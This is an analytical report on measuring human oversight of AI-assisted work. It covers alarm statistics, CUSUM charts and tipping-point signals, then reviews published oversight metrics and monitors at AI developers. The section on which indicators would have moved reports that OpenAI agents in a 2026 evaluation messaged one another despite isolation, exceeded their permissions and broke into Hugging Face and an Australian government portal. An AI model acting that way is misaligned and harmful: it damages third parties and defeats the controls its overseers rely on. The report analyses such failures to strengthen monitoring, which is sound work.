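Suppose an operation has one serious accident a year on average, and that the accidents are independent of one another. By chance, about 37% of years will have no accident and 26% will have two or more. Managers who set an alarm at four or more accidents in a year will have a false alarm in only 1.9% of years. But if drift doubles the average to two a year, the alarm will go off in only 14% of years. Lowering the threshold detects more and also raises more false alarms:

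| Accidents in a year that trigger the alarm | False alarms, when the average is one a year | Detection, when the average is two a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 59% |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 32% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14% |

None of these thresholds works well. Managers could instead count accidents over nine years and set the alarm at 15. They would detect the doubling 79% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm, but nine years is far too long to wait.

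A record of no accidents is also weak evidence. If an accident has probability *p* each day, the chance of *n* days without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. When an event has not occurred in *n* observations, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is larger than about 30.

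After 60 working days without a serious case, the insurer can conclude only that such cases probably happen less often than once every 20 days. In the running example, the drifted office had one every 141 days on average. To rule out that rate, the insurer would need about 423 working days without a serious case, and even an office that had not drifted would have only a 36% chance of going that long without one.

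The rule also assumes that the rate stayed constant and that somebody would have noticed an event. Four safe years followed by a dangerous one can produce the same clean record as five safe years. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

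The rule is more useful for audits, where the insurer can choose the sample size. If a senior assessor rechecks 200 approved drafts and finds no errors, the error rate among approved drafts is probably below 1.5%. That rate was 2.2% at the start of the running example, so this result would be good evidence of improvement.

### Injury rates

Minor injuries are more common than serious accidents, but most companies still have too few to measure a change reliably. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Companies use it to select contractors, judge managers and track whether safety programmes are working.

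A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but the difference is not statistically significant. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours of work (a year's work for 150,000 people) to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

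They also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and concluded that 96–98% of the variation in TRIR was random. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They found no association between TRIR and deaths, which is apparently the result Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues cited in their review.

The paper reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which cannot be right, because ten companies would have needed about 109 million full-time workers. The confidence intervals do not depend on this figure. The result on deaths is less certain, because deaths are so rare that a weak association could easily go undetected in data from ten companies. Yorio and colleagues found a small association between injuries and deaths, but they had records from almost 25,000 mines.

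Hallowell and colleagues recommend measures that frequently assess the safety system itself. Planted errors are one such measure. An insurer that plants ten errors a week gets ten observations of its reviewers, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time, with a line at its usual level and limits that the measure would rarely cross by chance alone. The limits are conventionally three standard deviations from the usual level. If reviewers normally miss 20% of planted errors and the insurer plants ten a week, it expects two misses a week with a standard deviation of 1.3. The upper limit is 5.8, so six misses in a week trigger an alarm.

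At the usual miss rate, the chart raises a false alarm about once in three years. If the miss rate doubles to 40%, the chart raises the alarm in about 17% of weeks, so detection takes six weeks on average. The chart is slow because it judges each week separately. Reviewers miss four errors in a typical week at that rate, but even a long run of such weeks would not raise the alarm.

### The cumulative sum chart

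A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects lasting changes sooner because it adds up evidence from one observation to the next. For planted errors it works like this:

1. The insurer chooses the normal miss rate, here 20%, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, here 40%.
2. For each miss, it adds ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) = 0.693 to a running total, because a miss is twice as likely at the higher rate.
3. For each catch, it subtracts 0.288, because a catch is only three-quarters as likely at the higher rate, and ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80) = −0.288.
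4. If the total would fall below zero, the insurer resets it to zero.
5. When the total reaches 5, the alarm goes off.

Nine planted errors might produce these totals:

| Planted error | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.288 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Caught | −0.288 | 0.405 |
| 4 | Caught | −0.288 | 0.118 |
| 5 | Caught | −0.288 | 0 |
| 6 | Missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
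| 7 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.386 |
| 8 | Caught | −0.288 | 1.099 |
| 9 | Missed | +0.693 | 1.792 |

The reset to zero keeps a long period of good results from driving the total so far below zero that it hides a later decline. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) describes a proof that no method with the same minimum average gap between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. But this holds only if the insurer has specified both miss rates correctly.

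When the miss rate is 40%, each planted error adds an average of 0.4 × 0.6931 − 0.6 × 0.2877 = 0.105 to the total, so reaching 5 takes roughly 48 planted errors on average. An unlucky run of catches can delay detection. A formula in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper bound of about 65 for the average.

The same paper shows that the average gap between false alarms is at least e⁵, or about 148 planted errors. This is a very cautious minimum. An approximation in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* puts the gap at around 2,400. In weeks, the figures depend on how many errors the insurer plants:

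| Planted errors per week | Average time to detect a rise from 20% to 40% | Minimum average gap between false alarms | Approximate average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 9 years |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks | 4.6 years |
| 25 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.8 years |
| 60 | 4 working days | 2.5 weeks | 9 months |

With ten planted errors a week, CUSUM is somewhat faster than the weekly control chart and raises fewer false alarms. Its false alarms average 4.6 years apart but come at nearly random times, so the chance of one in any given year is about one in five. An insurer that could tolerate more false alarms could set the alarm threshold at 3. Detection would then take about 29 planted errors, but false alarms would be roughly seven times as frequent.

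Any method that rarely raises false alarms needs a lot of evidence before it reacts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect where a language model starts to invent things. Each token, a word or part of a word, supplies about 3.5 units of evidence on average, so in theory CUSUM can detect the change in as few as one or two tokens. A planted error supplies only 0.105 units, because reviewers miss planted errors fairly often whether or not they have drifted.

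Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. A chart designed to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% would need about 177 planted errors, more than three times as many as for a rise to 40%. In the running example, the catch rate falls from 80% to 41%, so the miss rate rises to 59%. If that happened all at once, the chart described above would detect it after about 17 planted errors, or less than two weeks at ten a week.

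### Baselines that drift

The CUSUM calculation treats the 20% baseline as known, but the insurer has to estimate it. If reviewers miss 20 of the first 100 planted errors, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. If it was 28% all along, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 200 planted errors instead of every 2,400. A larger initial test reduces this risk.

Regularly updating the baseline can hide slow drift. Suppose the miss rate starts at 20% and rises by two percentage points every quarter, and the insurer compares each quarter with the previous one. With 130 planted errors a quarter, the difference between two quarters has a standard error of about five points, so a two-point rise looks like chance every time. After ten quarters the miss rate has doubled to 40%. If the insurer had kept the original 20% as its baseline and set a limit three standard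 errors above it, the miss rate would have crossed that limit after about six quarters.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they search for signs that an ecosystem is about to change abruptly. They usually calculate statistics over a moving window of recent data. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings point out that researchers choose the window's length arbitrarily and the choice can affect the result. The method also treats the system as steady within each window, although the point is to detect whether it is changing.

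The insurer should therefore keep the original baseline and give a written reason for any change to it. The chart can also show a recent average beside the baseline to help reveal sudden changes.

### When the AI changes

A new version of the AI justifies a new baseline for some indicators, such as the override rate, which should fall if the AI makes fewer errors. But if the supplier releases a new version every three months and the insurer restarts every chart each time, slow drift will again become part of the baseline and the charts won't show it.

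The insurer can avoid this by continuing to plant some of the old kinds of error alongside new ones taken from the new version. Suppose reviewers still catch 80% of the old kinds but only 55% of the new ones. Their skill and attention have probably not declined, but the new version makes errors that they are worse at spotting. If they also start to miss more of the old kinds, their skill or attention probably has declined, although they may have stopped looking for errors that the new version no longer makes.

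The slip rate, estimated from audits, never needs a new baseline. A wrong decision harms the claimant whichever version drafted it, so the insurer should compare the slip rate with the same limit before and after each release. Keeping the limit fixed also covers the case where a new version and a less careful team each look acceptable alone but together send out more wrong decisions.

### Watching many indicators at once

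False alarms accumulate when an organisation watches many indicators. If each of 20 independent indicators raises a false alarm in 5% of months, 64% of months will have at least one.

An insurer that kept a separate CUSUM chart for each of its ten reviewers would get false alarms more often than with a single chart. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025), which concerns faults in communication networks, shows how to correct for this. With *E* charts and an alarm at *h*, the guaranteed average gap between false alarms falls from eʰ to eʰ ÷ (*E* + 1). If each round gives every reviewer one planted error, the guaranteed gap for ten charts with the alarm at 5 falls from 148 rounds to about 13. Raising the alarm to 7.4 restores the original guarantee, but detecting a decline in one reviewer then takes about 71 planted errors instead of 48.

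If the insurer plants only ten errors a week, each reviewer sees one, and an individual chart takes 71 weeks to detect a decline. A single chart for the whole team uses all ten results and would detect a shared decline in about five weeks. Individual charts are therefore worthwhile only if the insurer plants many more errors.

Combining indicators can reduce false alarms or speed up detection. Suppose each of two indicators raises a false alarm in 5% of months and detects real drift in 60% of months, and that the two fail independently:

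| Rule | False alarms | Drift detected |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5% | 60% |
| Act if either raises an alarm | 9.8% | 84% |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 0.3% | 36% |

Requiring both indicators to change before raising an alarm prevents few false alarms if the same harmless cause usually affects both. For example, a new version of the AI that writes shorter and more accurate drafts may lower both the override rate and the review time.

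Planted errors and audits of approved drafts are a better pair because they have different weaknesses. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, which does not affect the audits, and only the audits depend on the senior assessor's judgement. If audit results get worse while planted-error results stay the same, the likely causes are a higher AI error rate or a kind of error that the insurer has not planted.

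The insurer can also add both kinds of evidence to the same CUSUM total. Suppose each week it plants ten errors and audits 50 approved drafts, and the AI error rate stays at 10%. Using both would cut the average time to detect a doubled miss rate from nearly five weeks to about three and a half. But a rise in the AI error rate would also increase this total, so the insurer should keep the separate charts to identify the cause.

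### Signs of a tipping point

In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues suggested that the same warning signs may appear in many kinds of system as they approach a tipping point, where a system suddenly shifts from one state to another. Their examples included ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

The theory concerns how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. A ball in a steep bowl rolls back to the centre quickly after a push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the same push moves the ball further and it returns more slowly. In *Anticipating critical transitions* (2012), Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues explain that when recovery slows, measurements vary more. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, because the system has recovered less in between.

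The claims queue similarly takes longer to recover as the number of new drafts approaches the team's capacity. Suppose the team can review 1,200 drafts a day and starts Monday with a backlog of 400. With 1,000 new drafts a day, it clears the backlog in two days. With 1,100 it needs four days, and with 1,180 it needs 20. The queue could also have a tipping point if hurried reviewers let more errors through and the resulting complaints created more work, making reviewers hurry even more.

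But the evidence for generic warning signs is poor. Boettiger and Hastings tested one such sign, rising variance, on a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas that researchers had pushed towards collapse, and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then generated 500 series from each.

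| Dataset | Shifts detected, with 5% false alarms | False alarms, if the method detects 90% of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 81% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 93% |

An alarm that went off at random in 5% of cases would do about as well on the last two datasets. The simulated systems also behaved as the theory assumes, which made the test easier. A second method, which compared how well the two models fitted the data, detected 61%, 34% and 100% of shifts at the same false-alarm rate. Like CUSUM, it specifies in advance what a change should look like, but it needs a suitable model and enough data. The glaciation record had 121 observations and the water-flea record had only 16.

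A successful test on past collapses can also be misleading. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in conditions that never worsened. They studied 266 that collapsed purely by chance and found that, before collapsing, these tended to show both traces that slower recovery leaves in data. But a run of chance events had carried the populations quickly away from their stable state, and their recovery had not slowed. A researcher who examined only the collapses could conclude that the signals had predicted them. Rasmussen's court reports and Turner's accident histories have the same weakness.

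Drake proposed using this pattern to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that the pattern appears before any unusually large fluctuation, even in a system with only one stable state, which cannot tip. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (2019), Jäger and Füllsack identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs without ever tipping.

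O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long records from nine lakes and found few changes that fitted the theory of tipping points. Most of the early warning signs they tested performed no better than chance. Signs that combined several measurements did only slightly better than those based on one, so adding indicators does not help much if the theory does not fit.

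Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that slow recovery does not precede every abrupt shift and can have other causes. The insurer still has good reason to track how long its queue takes to recover, because it knows why a longer recovery means less spare capacity, but it has no comparable reason to treat a more variable override rate as a sign of imminent failure.

### Failures without a trend

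Some failures have no gradual decline for an indicator to detect. Boettiger and Hastings list three ways this can happen, and each has an equivalent in the claims office:

- A large shock arrives from outside, such as a storm that doubles the number of claims overnight.
- Several ordinary events coincide by chance, such as three reviewers falling ill on the busiest day of the month.
- Conditions change too quickly for a trend to appear, for example when a team leader suddenly lets reviewers approve every draft unread.

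Systems can also collapse without the usual warning signs even when conditions worsen gradually. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed this in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. In some systems the signs may even reverse, with recovery becoming faster and variance falling as a transition approaches, according to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*.

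A system is more likely to fail suddenly when its parts are similar and closely connected. Scheffer and colleagues explain that such systems can repair local damage repeatedly and then fail all at once. Caribbean coral reefs had recovered from repeated storms and seemed resilient, until a disease that killed sea urchins led to a large-scale collapse in the 1980s. The ten reviewers could pose the same risk if they all use the same AI and have learned the same shortcuts. They may make up for one another's lapses on ordinary days, but they could all miss a new kind of error at once.

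An indicator cannot warn of such a failure beforehand, but it can help people discover it sooner. If reviewers began approving every draft unread on Monday morning, they would miss every planted error, and the eighth miss would take the CUSUM total above 5. With two planted errors a day, that would happen on Thursday, after about 480 wrong decisions had gone out. With 12 a day, it would happen on Monday afternoon, after about 80.

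## Oversight indicators at AI developers

AI developers use AI for much of their own research, so they face the same problem as the claims office on a larger scale. AI agents write code, run experiments and analyse results, and the companies rely on human researchers to catch the mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some figures on this work. OpenAI's agents caused serious incidents in 2026, which provide a rough test of whether such figures could have given a warning.

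### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and development (R&D), and with what effects. They define oversight as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing an agent's output for errors. The quantity they care about most is:

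oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

A company's capacity for oversight is the expertise, staff time and tools it could use. The oversight it achieves may fall well short of that capacity, because the company may leave much of it idle to save money or through negligence.

In the claims office, the gap can be measured roughly in hours. Thorough review of 1,200 drafts takes 50 hours a day, and the ten reviewers have 60. If they spend only 35 of those hours reading drafts, the gap is 15 hours despite the spare capacity. At 6,000 drafts a day, thorough review would take 250 hours, so the gap would be at least 190 hours even if the reviewers used all 60. AI research has no comparable unit, because an hour spent checking a chart is not the same as an hour spent checking how the next model will be trained. Chan and colleagues therefore track the parts of the gap separately.

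Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. But agents leave extensive logs, which are easier to audit than a person's work, and software can do some of the checking. Automation may also give researchers more time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might use that time to develop more powerful AI, which would need more oversight.

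### Four metrics of human checking

Four of the 14 metrics bear most directly on human checking:

| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allocation | How researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output | Moderate | Time spent does not show the quality of a review |
| Defects by level of review | The share of AI outputs with defects, what review they had, and when somebody found the defect | Low to moderate | Nobody can count a defect that nobody has found |
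| Permission lists | What agents may do, and what human approval each action needs | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run or releasing a model | Low to moderate | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |

Chan and colleagues are inconsistent about the last of these, since they also list it among the most feasible places for a company to start. A company can easily collect the answers by adding a few questions to the form that managers sign before a big training run, but it is harder to define which decisions count as high-stakes.

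A permission list can give early warning of a policy change, such as a new rule that lets agents alter live software without approval. It is much less useful for detecting drift in how the policy is followed. For example, a requirement that a person approve every change will stay on the list even if approval becomes a formality.

The defect metric comes closest to measuring what review achieves, but it leaves out undiscovered defects. If reviewers found 80 defects and colleagues found 20 later, the catch rate appears to be 80%, but it is really 57% if another 40 remain undiscovered. Comparing defects across levels of review can also mislead, because developers tend to examine risky changes most closely. Closely reviewed work may therefore have more defects than work that nobody read. A company could correct for this by giving extra review to a random sample of changes.

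Bodkin and colleagues criticise the metrics as lagging, and Chan and colleagues concede that many are. Both mean that the metrics measure automation that has already happened, whereas lagging indicators of accidents measure past harm. A permission list describes automation that a company has already introduced, but it may still change months before an agent does any harm.

Chan and colleagues also propose a planted-error test, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and records how often its oversight catches the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitoring. Their comprehension audits are meant to examine people's understanding instead.

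### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of R&D that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of computing power. By August, the company's AI model Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At this level, the second-highest on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, the AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none was fully autonomous.

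The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads, reported as 26%, is a better indicator of how much oversight Anthropic needs than of how much it achieves. The definition of "leads" includes a human supervisor, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the supervisor need not understand the work. The share could double whether checking improved or collapsed. The measurement also relies on AI to rate AI's contribution, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk.

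In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. A software monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A second system checked agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore saw about one transcript in every one to two million through this route.

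The software monitor has complete coverage, but its block rate is as ambiguous as the insurer's override rate. Blocks may be rare because agents seldom do anything dangerous, or because the monitor misses most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic could find out which by sending known bad actions through the system, and could publish the share that each stage stopped.

If staff only have time to read 50 cases, the count of escalations will stay at 50 even if the number of serious cases grows tenfold. A better indicator would be the severity of the 51st case, the most serious one that no person looked at.

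Anthropic also reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in one week of July. This figure measures only activity, like the training logs that highway agencies keep.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI reports how often people have to step in. Over the six months before its September 2026 report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé*. In its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company gave the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

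| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September figure is a share of successful tasks, while the November figures are shares of all tasks, so readers cannot subtract one from the other. Both reports could be right if agents completed 35 of 100 long tasks alone and another 40 with help, since 53% of the successes would then have needed intervention.

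A change in the mix of tasks could explain part of the rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may now delegate different work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers had gone from an even split between these two types to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall success rate would have risen from 52% to 68% with no improvement in the agents.

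Less careful supervision could have the same effect. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Suppose agents do 23 of 100 tasks correctly, and the company counts a task as successful when nobody objects. If researchers notice the faults in all of the other 77, the recorded rate of unaided success is 23%. If they later overlook the faults in 23 of those 77, the recorded rate doubles to 46%. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, during this period, so much of the increase it reported probably came from better AI.

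Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing to a published measure of human understanding, but a poor one. A researcher may intervene after reading the code and finding a flaw, or may see only that a program has crashed and tell the agent to try again. OpenAI could separate these cases by recording what prompted each intervention. A fall in interventions prompted by reading the code would be more worrying than a fall in those prompted by crashes.

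### Attention per agent

In October 2026 Anthropic published a report on employment at the company. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, the share of interactive AI sessions spent on what the report calls meta-work (setting up, directing and supervising AI) rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Because this is a share of sessions, it does not measure how much of their working day staff spend managing agents. It also does not isolate checking, since writing longer instructions would raise it too.

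The ratio of agents' hours to people's hours is a better guide to how thinly people must spread their attention. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August, agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research teams. If every employee spent 15 minutes of each hour checking agents, each hour of agent work would get 2.5 minutes of checking across the company, but only 47 seconds in research. OpenAI's ratio was 3.1 in mid-August, although the companies may count agents' hours differently.

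The ratio is most useful for comparing a team with its own past, because the amount of material to review in an hour of agent work varies. An agent might spend the hour waiting for a calculation to finish. Infobae reports that the agent time each OpenAI researcher used grew 11-fold between May and October, and that two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during their busiest periods. Review time per researcher cannot have grown nearly that much, so people must be examining a smaller share of what agents do, relying more on software to review it, or both.

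Anthropic's agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which could be a sign that human attention was in short supply. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck there. Waiting is inefficient but fairly safe, because an agent does not act without approval while it waits for it. If the share of time spent waiting fell, managers would need to know whether people were answering sooner or had told the agents not to ask.

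Anthropic said it had found no sign of falling quality, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). That is weak reassurance without a measure of defects by level of review, because the software company that doubled its output also saw little change in the results it could measure.

### Figures without thresholds

Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a level at which these metrics would trigger limits on its work. Both companies have thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, made in one year. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability is a model that helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said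 they would rather work with the newest model than with a 2024 model and such an engineer.

These thresholds are about speed, so a company could stay below them while nobody read the code, or exceed them with excellent oversight. An oversight threshold would have to be based on the checking itself. For example, a company could limit its number of agents if reviewers stopped fewer than 70% of planted faults.

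Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations permanent access, which would help if they can publish what they find.

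### Which indicators would have moved?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI afterwards paused some training. A METR investigation published in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although each was supposed to work in isolation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

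Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused one model internally after smaller incidents. In August, it also learned of an intrusion into an Australian government portal on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack.

Most of the figures that developers publish would have given no clear warning. The share of work that AI leads was rising anyway, and it measures ordinary research. The number of interventions would not have increased, because people do not intervene in something they have not noticed. A permission list would not have changed, because it records what agents are allowed to do, and these agents exceeded their permissions.

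Traffic between the agents would have been a much better indicator. Its normal level was zero, so even a few messages would have meant that a safeguard had failed, with no dispute about the baseline. Somebody using Leveson's method could have identified this indicator before METR's report made it an easy choice, because the evaluation depended on the agents being unable to communicate with one another, an assumption that could have been written down and checked.

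Another of Chan and colleagues' metrics is the number and severity of attempts by AI to subvert the company's work. This metric might also have changed if OpenAI's smaller incidents counted as such attempts. OpenAI noticed those incidents and paused a model over them. The breach still happened, so at least part of the problem was that people saw a warning and responded too narrowly.

### Time to discovery

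OpenAI's incident report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI did not learn of the Australian intrusion for at least 44 days. The delay between a failure and its discovery is worth tracking as a separate indicator, though two cases cannot establish a trend. Chan and colleagues include this delay in their defect metric.

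The longer a problem goes undetected, the more harm accumulates. After the drift in the claims office, the insurer sends out 47 more wrong decisions a day. That adds up to 470 if managers discover the problem in ten working days, and 2,820 if they take a quarter.

A growing delay in discovering failures may be an early sign that people understand less of what their systems do, even if the number of failures stays the same. The organisation should also record who discovers each failure. If outsiders find a growing share, its own monitoring is probably falling behind.

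The average delay can mislead when detection improves. Suppose the insurer discovers five errors after 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 days, an average of 3.4 days. A new audit then finds an error that had gone unnoticed for 90 days, which raises the average to almost 18. The indicator got worse even though the audit made the office safer. Reporting the median as well helps, since it rises only from 3 days to 3.5.

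Late discovery also makes the recent past look safer than it was. Suppose 100 defects get past review every month, and colleagues find 20% of the remaining ones each month afterward. They know of 20 after one month and 74 after six. A chart of known defects by month would therefore show a steep improvement that never happened. A fair comparison counts only the defects found within a fixed time after each piece of work was finished, such as 30 days. OpenAI had the same problem in July, when its record for June did not yet include the Australian intrusion.

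### Warnings that led to nothing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Now that the Hugging Face breach has happened, the smaller incidents at OpenAI look like obvious warnings. To judge how much warning they gave, an investigator would have to count similar incidents that were not followed by a breach.

Suppose a developer carries out 100 training runs. Two of them end in a serious breach, and both of those had a minor incident beforehand. An investigator who examines only the breaches finds a warning every time. How much this means depends on the other 98 runs:

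| | Minor incidents are uncommon | Minor incidents are common |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a minor incident | 20 | 90 |
| Of these, runs that ended in a breach | 2 (10%) | 2 (2.2%) |
| Chance that both breaches would follow a minor incident by coincidence | 4% | 81% |

Minor incidents are probably a real warning if they are uncommon, although a developer who stopped every run that had one would stop 18 harmless runs to prevent two breaches. If they are common, we would expect to find one before each breach by chance. Developers can check how common they are because they have logs of the runs that had no breach.

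The developer needs to define "minor incident" before looking at the run logs. Otherwise investigators will search the failed runs more thoroughly and count oddities they would have ignored in successful ones. One safeguard is to give investigators records from both kinds of run, with everything that reveals the outcome removed, and ask which runs they would have stopped.

Incident counts also need adjusting for the amount of work agents do. If minor incidents doubled while agents' hours grew 11-fold, the rate per hour would fall by 82%. The agents would be behaving better, but staff would still have twice as many incidents to investigate.

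Pauses also make false alarms harder to count. If a developer stops a run after a minor incident and no breach follows, the warning may have been false, or the pause may have prevented a breach. Counting all such cases as false alarms would make a useful indicator look worse the more consistently people acted on it. The developer should list these cases separately, and could replay some paused runs in an isolated environment to see what the agents would have done next.

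## How indicators are gamed, ignored or acted on

An indicator may detect drift in time and still not prevent harm. The people whose work it measures and the managers who receive the results both have reasons to avoid a bad figure, so workers may game the indicator and managers may explain the result away.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but his observation, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any indicator that people can influence. In the same decade the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim, called Campbell's law, that the more heavily people use a figure to make decisions, the more they will manipulate it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

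Suppose the insurer sets its reviewers a target for opening claimants' documents. Goodhart's law predicts that the share of documents opened will stop being a reliable measure of careful review. Campbell's law predicts that review itself may get worse, because reviewers spend time clicking that they used to spend reading.

*Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2013) describes a contractor that earned bonuses for low injury rates at three nuclear plants. Between 2004 and 2006, its safety manager, Walter Cardin, failed to properly record more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and the company collected over $2.5 million in bonuses. BP's injury rate at Texas City measured the wrong hazard, whereas this contractor's rate was unreliable even as a measure of injuries. Some employees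 testified that they had received proper medical treatment late or not at all. The company later repaid twice the bonuses, and a judge sentenced Cardin to 78 months in prison. According to the prosecutor, the fraud also made workers more reluctant to report injuries and led employers to leave hazards unaddressed, which is the kind of distortion Campbell described.

One fraud does not show how common under-reporting is. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries in 2010. It found only two studies of whether incentive schemes affect reporting. Neither found a link, although experts suspected one. The studies are weak evidence that there is none, because unreported injuries are hard to count.

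In a March 2012 memo, described in SHRM's *OSHA Targets Safety Incentive Programs*, the US safety regulator OSHA warned that linking managers' bonuses to lower reported injury rates could lead to unlawful discrimination. By 2013 it had also barred such rate-based schemes from two programmes that exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections.

### Trivial edits and open windows

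Measures of AI review are at least as easy to manipulate. Suppose the insurer notices that its override rate has fallen to 5.9% and orders reviewers to change at least 10% of drafts. They currently change 71 a day, so they need to change another 49. The quickest way to do this is to reword the greeting in 49 correct drafts. The override rate returns to 10%, but the office still sends out 71 wrong decisions a day. If the insurer counts only changes to the decision or the sum, reviewers may alter those instead and introduce errors into correct drafts.

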